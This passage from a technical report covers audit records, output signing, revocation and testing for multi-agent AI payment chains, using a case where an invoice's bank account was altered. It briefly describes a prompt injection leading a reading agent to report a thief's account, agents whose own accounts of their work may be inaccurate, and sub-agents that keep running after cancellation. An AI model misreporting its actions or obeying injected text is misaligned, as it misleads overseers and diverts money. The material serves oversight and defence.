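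This argument is weaker when the deployer is a person using a shopping agent. That person can't negotiate the vendor's contract and may be unable to limit the agent's access, so the company that designed the agent's permissions should bear more of the loss.

Under any of these arrangements, someone has to prove what happened. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, want developers to design agents so that auditors can trace their actions and assign liability. In the second payment case, the manufacturer's claim depends on proof that the account number was correct when it reached the vendor and wrong when it came back.

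## Tracing, withdrawing and testing delegated authority

Many logs can't show where an account number changed or who handled the invoice. According to *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), services often log an agent's call as if the user had made it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) proposes a fuller log entry for calls between agents, with both agents' identities, the task, the permissions, the time and the outcome. That entry would show that the orchestrator called the payment agent and the payment succeeded, but it has no field for an approval or for the content that prompted the request.

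### What a record must hold

To reconstruct a payment, an outsider needs the original request, each grant with its limits, everyone who acted, the content they relied on and its source, any approval, and the result. The record below covers the case where the vendor sent the invoice to a text-recognition company without consent. Suppose the controller had approved the bill and the payment agent still had its old bank credential.

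| Field | Entry | What nobody could answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | Clerk, Monday 09:12: pay this week's invoices from approved suppliers, up to €5,000 each and €12,000 in all | Did anyone ask for a payment like this one? |
| Grants and limits | Clerk to orchestrator: as above. Orchestrator to payment agent: no limits. Bank credential: €100,000 a day | Where did the clerk's limits go missing? |
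| Actors | Clerk, controller, orchestrator, vendor's reading agent, text-recognition company, payment agent, bank | Who could have changed the account number? |
| Content and source | Invoice 1112 as sent to the vendor: account ending 4410. Vendor's summary: account ending 7731 | Was the number already wrong when it reached the vendor? |
| Approval | Controller, Monday 10:40: approved "€9,400, invoice 1112" on a screen without an account number | Did the controller agree to the new account? |
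| Result | Bank, Monday 10:42: paid €9,400 to the account ending 7731 | Did the money leave, and only once? |

*Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a proposed design for such records, saves the wording of the approval request along with the approver's name. In this case, the wording shows that the controller never saw the new account. The design also saves the policy version in force and a hash of each source. A hash is a short code, computed from a file, that changes whenever the file does. The manufacturer can use the hash to check that a stored invoice is the one it sent.

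The software around the agent should write these entries, because the agent's own account may be wrong. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) describes a system in which an agent keeps a record of its work while three separate programs capture its tool calls, commands and file changes. Another program later compares the agent's record with what they captured and scores the agent's accuracy.

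Sources disagree about whether to keep the model's written reasoning. *Agent Flight Recorder* leaves it out and keeps only the action the model proposed. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends logging it, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved information. Reid and colleagues warn that a model's reasoning may not match what it then does, but still count it among the best tools for understanding a decision. It seems reasonable to keep the reasoning for a limited time as a source of leads, such as which document to examine, but it can't replace any of the six fields.

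The Singapore document makes the operator of the orchestration layer responsible for keeping records consistent across companies. Here the operator is the manufacturer, which can't write the vendor's entries. If the vendor refuses to provide them, the manufacturer can still compare the invoice it sent with the summary it received. This shows that the change happened on the vendor's side, but not whether the vendor or a subcontractor made it. Tallam builds on the same idea, that an incomplete record can still rule out some explanations of what happened.

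### Signing outputs and handovers

The vendor could reply that it returned the right number and that the manufacturer's log is wrong. Liu and Yu (2026), in *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems*, propose signatures that would help settle such a dispute. In the payment chain, their scheme would work like this:

1. The manufacturer's software signs a record of the task it sends, with a hash of the invoice.
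2. The vendor's agent writes its summary. The vendor's software hashes the exact text and puts the hash in a new record, along with the vendor's name, an expiry time, a single-use number and the record's position in the chain.
3. Both companies sign a statement that links the new record to the manufacturer's.
4. The vendor's software signs the finished record and returns it with the summary.
5. Anyone who later receives the whole path can check the hashes and signatures against a list of the companies' public keys.

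The agent never holds the signing key, so a prompt injection can change what the agent writes but can't forge the record of it.

A simpler version omits step 3. Each record contains a hash of the one before it, and only the company that creates a record signs it. This works while every key stays secret, because nobody can remove or alter an earlier record without breaking a later hash. But a thief who steals the vendor's key can write a summary with his own account number, add a hash of one of the manufacturer's genuine records, and sign the result as the vendor. The hash and the signature are correct, so anyone who checks the path will conclude that the manufacturer gave the vendor this job. Liu and Yu also tried a version that hashes all the earlier records together (a Merkle tree), but the thief can compute that hash too.

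With co-signing, he also needs the manufacturer's signature on the link. Liu and Yu prove that he has practically no chance of forging it if the underlying cryptography is sound. The protection fails if he has both companies' keys. He can also still rewrite records of handovers inside the vendor, because only the vendor signs those. Before signing, the manufacturer's software must check that each link matches a job it sent, or it would sign the forged link too.

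Liu and Yu timed the scheme on a laptop, with three programs standing in for separate companies and a Llama 3.1 model writing the output. Each version ran 30 tasks, which took an average of 813 milliseconds with co-signing and 771 without signatures, a difference of 5.5%. The simpler version should have been faster than co-signing but averaged 826 milliseconds, so some of these differences are probably noise. Creating the co-signed record took about 12 milliseconds and checking it about 17. The evidence was 2,096 bytes, 228 more than in the simpler version. In a separate test on three cloud servers, without a language model, creating and checking a record together took less than 9 milliseconds. That test left out encrypted connections and a key-management service, which a real deployment would probably need.

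The manufacturer has to be online whenever the vendor needs its signature, and waiting for that signature may take longer than the computation. The handover fails if the manufacturer refuses or takes too long.

A valid signature shows which company released a text, but not why its agent wrote it. If an injected instruction made the reading agent report a thief's account, the vendor's software would sign the resulting summary like any other. The signature would be just as valid if the agent had misread its input or the text-recognition company had supplied a corrupted file. To tell these causes apart, an investigator needs the content the agent read.

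The scheme also relies on the vendor's software to sign what it actually released. In the payment case, the signatures would show that the number changed between the manufacturer's request and the vendor's reply, which supports a claim for up to €3,000. To claim more, the manufacturer also has to show that the vendor used a subcontractor without consent, and the signatures show this only if the vendor recorded the handover.

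### Cancelling a permission that agents are already using

Suppose the manufacturer discovers the loss on Tuesday and withdraws the clerk's grant while agents are still paying her invoices. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, divide a withdrawal into six stages:

1. The issuer of the permission records the withdrawal.
2. Its server queues a signed notice.
3. A receiving system acknowledges the notice.
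4. That system verifies and stores it.
5. Every gateway that might accept the permission starts refusing it.
6. No forbidden action takes effect during a set period afterwards.

A company that stops checking after stage 4 may wrongly believe that the withdrawal has worked. The researchers built a system with two receivers, each connected to four gateways, and cut the link between one receiver and its gateways. Both receivers acknowledged and stored the notice, but 112 of 225 test calls still took effect. Those were the calls assigned to the four cut-off gateways, so the share reflects the layout and not how often such failures happen. In another test, an agent running on GPT-4.1 mini chose its own calls. After a normal withdrawal, the gateway refused all 31 later calls. When the notice was stored but not enforced, the gateway allowed 344 calls, which made 145 changes to files and databases.

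Work that has already passed the gateway is harder to stop. Say the payment agent has scheduled a payment at the bank for Friday. On Wednesday, the orchestrator receives confirmation of the cancellation, the server revokes the token and the payment agent's process ends. The bank still pays on Friday. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, give a similar example and explain what each of these signs leaves open:

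| Sign | What it establishes | What may still happen |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation acknowledged | The agent's service accepted or attempted the cancellation | Work under way finishes, as do jobs passed to others |
| Process ended | One program stopped | Queued jobs and remote agents continue |
| Token revoked | The server no longer accepts that token | Tokens derived from it, or work already accepted, go through |

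In both the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent, cancellation is a request and doesn't guarantee that work has stopped. One method for checking whether it has stopped gives three possible verdicts: stopped, still active and unknown. If a company's vendor can't show what remains in its queue, the verdict is unknown, however long the company waits.

An agent can also be left running because its supervisor stopped without telling it. If a supervisor starts sub-agents and then crashes, it can't message them, but their processes and credentials may still work. Reid and colleagues recommend that an orchestrator shut down its sub-agents whenever someone shuts it down. They also recommend a fixed lifespan for each agent, which helps when the supervisor crashes, and a cap on the number of agents running at once.

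A single tool call can also continue after a cancellation. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested six open-source agent frameworks using small programs without a language model. In every framework, at least one way of running a tool let its action go through after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In five of them, this happened when the tool ran on a separate thread. The handling of timeouts varied more. OpenAI's Agents SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't interrupt, whereas CrewAI reports the timeout only after the late action has gone through. The tests show that these faults exist, but not how often they occur in practice. Khan proposes routing every action through a gate outside the framework that blocks any action from a cancelled run. The payment gateway could do this.

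### Stopping the right agents

If the payment agent works for both the clerk and the controller, withdrawing the clerk's grant shouldn't stop the controller's payments. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*, define which agents should lose their authority when someone withdraws a delegation *e* from a graph of delegations *G*:

*T* = reach(*G*) − reach(*G* without *e*)

Here, reach(*G*) is the set of agents that still have a chain of valid delegations from a recognised starting point, such as the clerk. *T* contains the agents whose chains all included *e*. *T* may include a subcontractor's agent, which a system that tracks only the manufacturer's own agents would miss.

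A system that withdraws two delegations at once must calculate their combined effect. Suppose the company withdraws both the clerk's and the controller's delegations to the payment agent. The agent would keep its authority if it lost only one of them, so a system that calculates the two results separately and then combines them would leave everyone's authority in place.

The formula has the same drawback for shared agents as Ibrahim and Li's graph, because the payment agent might finish the clerk's cancelled job with the controller's permission. Zhu and Wang avoid this by tying each job to a particular grant. After a withdrawal, a job can continue only if the system reauthorises the same action under another grant that is sufficient by itself.

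Some effects remain after the right agents have stopped. Zhou and Zhang (2026) point out in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* that a stored copy can remain after access to its source is lost. The vendor could therefore still have copies of the invoices after the manufacturer has cancelled the vendor's access.

### Short-lived tokens or constant lookups

A token that expires soon limits how long a withdrawn permission can work. Alternatively, the gateway can ask the authorisation server before every action whether the grant is still valid. Suppose 20 agents each work for eight hours and take 500 actions:

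| Method | Longest exposure after withdrawal | Requests to the server per day |
|---|---|---|
| 60-minute tokens | 60 minutes | 160 |
| 5-minute tokens | 5 minutes | 1,920 |
| Lookup before every action | Almost none | 10,000 |

Suppose the company withdraws the clerk's grant at 10:00. The payment agent makes a €2,000 payment every ten minutes, and the next is due at 10:05. If the agent renewed a 60-minute token at 09:50, the token works until 10:50, so the agent can make five more payments, totalling €10,000. A 5-minute token renewed at 09:58 would expire at 10:03, before the next payment.

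A withdrawn permission can also keep working longer with each hop. Suppose each agent exchanges its 60-minute token for a new one just before it expires, and the server doesn't recheck the clerk's grant. Three tokens in sequence could then keep her withdrawn permission working for almost three hours. The rule that no token may outlast the one it came from limits this to 60 minutes.

A thief would work faster than the agent normally does. The attacker who copied Cloudflare's support cases needed just over three minutes, so even a 5-minute token might have given them enough time. Looking up the permission on the server before each action stops a thief sooner, but only after someone has noticed the theft and withdrawn the permission. It also makes every action depend on the server, so if the server fails, the company has to stop work or let unchecked actions through. For payments, a lookup and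 a short delay are usually worth the trouble, while 5-minute tokens are probably enough for reading routine invoices.

### Five tests for a chain

A buyer or auditor can learn a lot about a chain without reading its code. The company should use small amounts and its own accounts for tests that might move money. The €9,400 request can go to a test copy of the bank's service.

| Test | Pass | Fail |
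|---|---|---|
| Pick a finished payment and trace it back | Someone who didn't build the chain reaches a person entitled to order the payment, and finds every limit and source | The trail ends at a shared account or at "the orchestrator asked" |
| Request €9,400 from the clerk's genuine login | The gateway refuses or asks the controller, but allows a valid €4,200 payment | The €9,400 goes through, or both payments fail |
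| Remove the origin label from an account number at one hop | The payment stops, and the log shows where the label disappeared | The payment goes through because the software trusts unlabelled data |
| Withdraw the clerk's grant after the first of several payments | No later payment goes out under her grant, and the controller's payments continue | A queued payment goes out, or the controller's payments stop too |
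| Ask the vendor for its part of the record | It arrives on time, matches the manufacturer's hashes and names every subcontractor | The vendor can't find the job, or writes a new explanation instead |

The auditor should choose the payment to trace, since the company might pick one with an unusually good record. Reid and colleagues suggest measuring how accurately reviewers reconstruct a finished task, how long they take, which handovers they miss and how confident they are. Reid and colleagues also note that some failures have no decisive step, because the harm came from many individually reasonable actions. A reviewer who blames such harm on one agent, or on the underlying model, has failed the test even if the record is complete.

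When testing the withdrawal of authority, the auditor should watch the bank account as well as the agents' status reports. The test is worth repeating with the orchestrator switched off abruptly, to see whether its sub-agents continue. If nobody can tell whether a scheduled payment is still pending, the chain should fail the test.

Passing a test once is weak evidence when the outcome depends on a model. Even 30 passes in a row are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 10%. A company with little time should start by tracing a payment, because this needs no special setup and the other tests are hard to interpret without a reliable record.

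### Costs and conflicts

A vendor may not want customers to see which subcontractors it uses, especially if it also works for those customers' competitors. The companies could exchange hashes while the work is under way and show the hashed content only to an investigator if there is a dispute, as far as the contract's audit rights allow. A plain hash doesn't hide an account number well, because someone can hash likely numbers until one matches. Adding a long, secret random value to the number before hashing prevents this.

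Invoice records also contain personal data. The GDPR generally requires companies to delete such data once they no longer need it, but removing an entry from a tamper-evident log breaks the hashes that protect the log. A company can instead keep invoices in a separate store and put only their hashes in the log. It can then delete an invoice without damaging the log, though it will no longer be able to show what the invoice contained. The retention period should therefore reflect how long the company has to bring a claim.

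Signatures need little storage. With 10,000 actions a day, three handovers per action and 2,096 bytes per handover, they take up about 23 gigabytes a year. If the company also keeps 400 kilobytes of model input for each action, that adds almost 1.5 terabytes a year.

Surapani and colleagues suggest keeping full records for high-risk actions and summaries for low-risk ones. But the risk may not be obvious at the time, as when an agent updated the supplier's email address from an invoice. It would be safer to delete old model inputs first and keep the six fields for every action that changes stored data.

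*Auditable Agents* (2026) argues that systems that block bad actions still need records to explain what they blocked and trace what they allowed, though some people would rather spend the money on blocking. If the gateway wrongly holds up a supplier's payment, for instance, staff need to know which limit or missing approval caused it.

Agents can produce far more records than people can review. Software can check every payment for a missing grant, an unlabelled account number or a hash that doesn't match, and send the payments with these problems to a reviewer, along with a small random sample of the rest. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's workload and planting known errors to see how many the reviewer catches. If reviewers miss most of the planted errors, the company should send them fewer cases or add reviewers before it collects more data.
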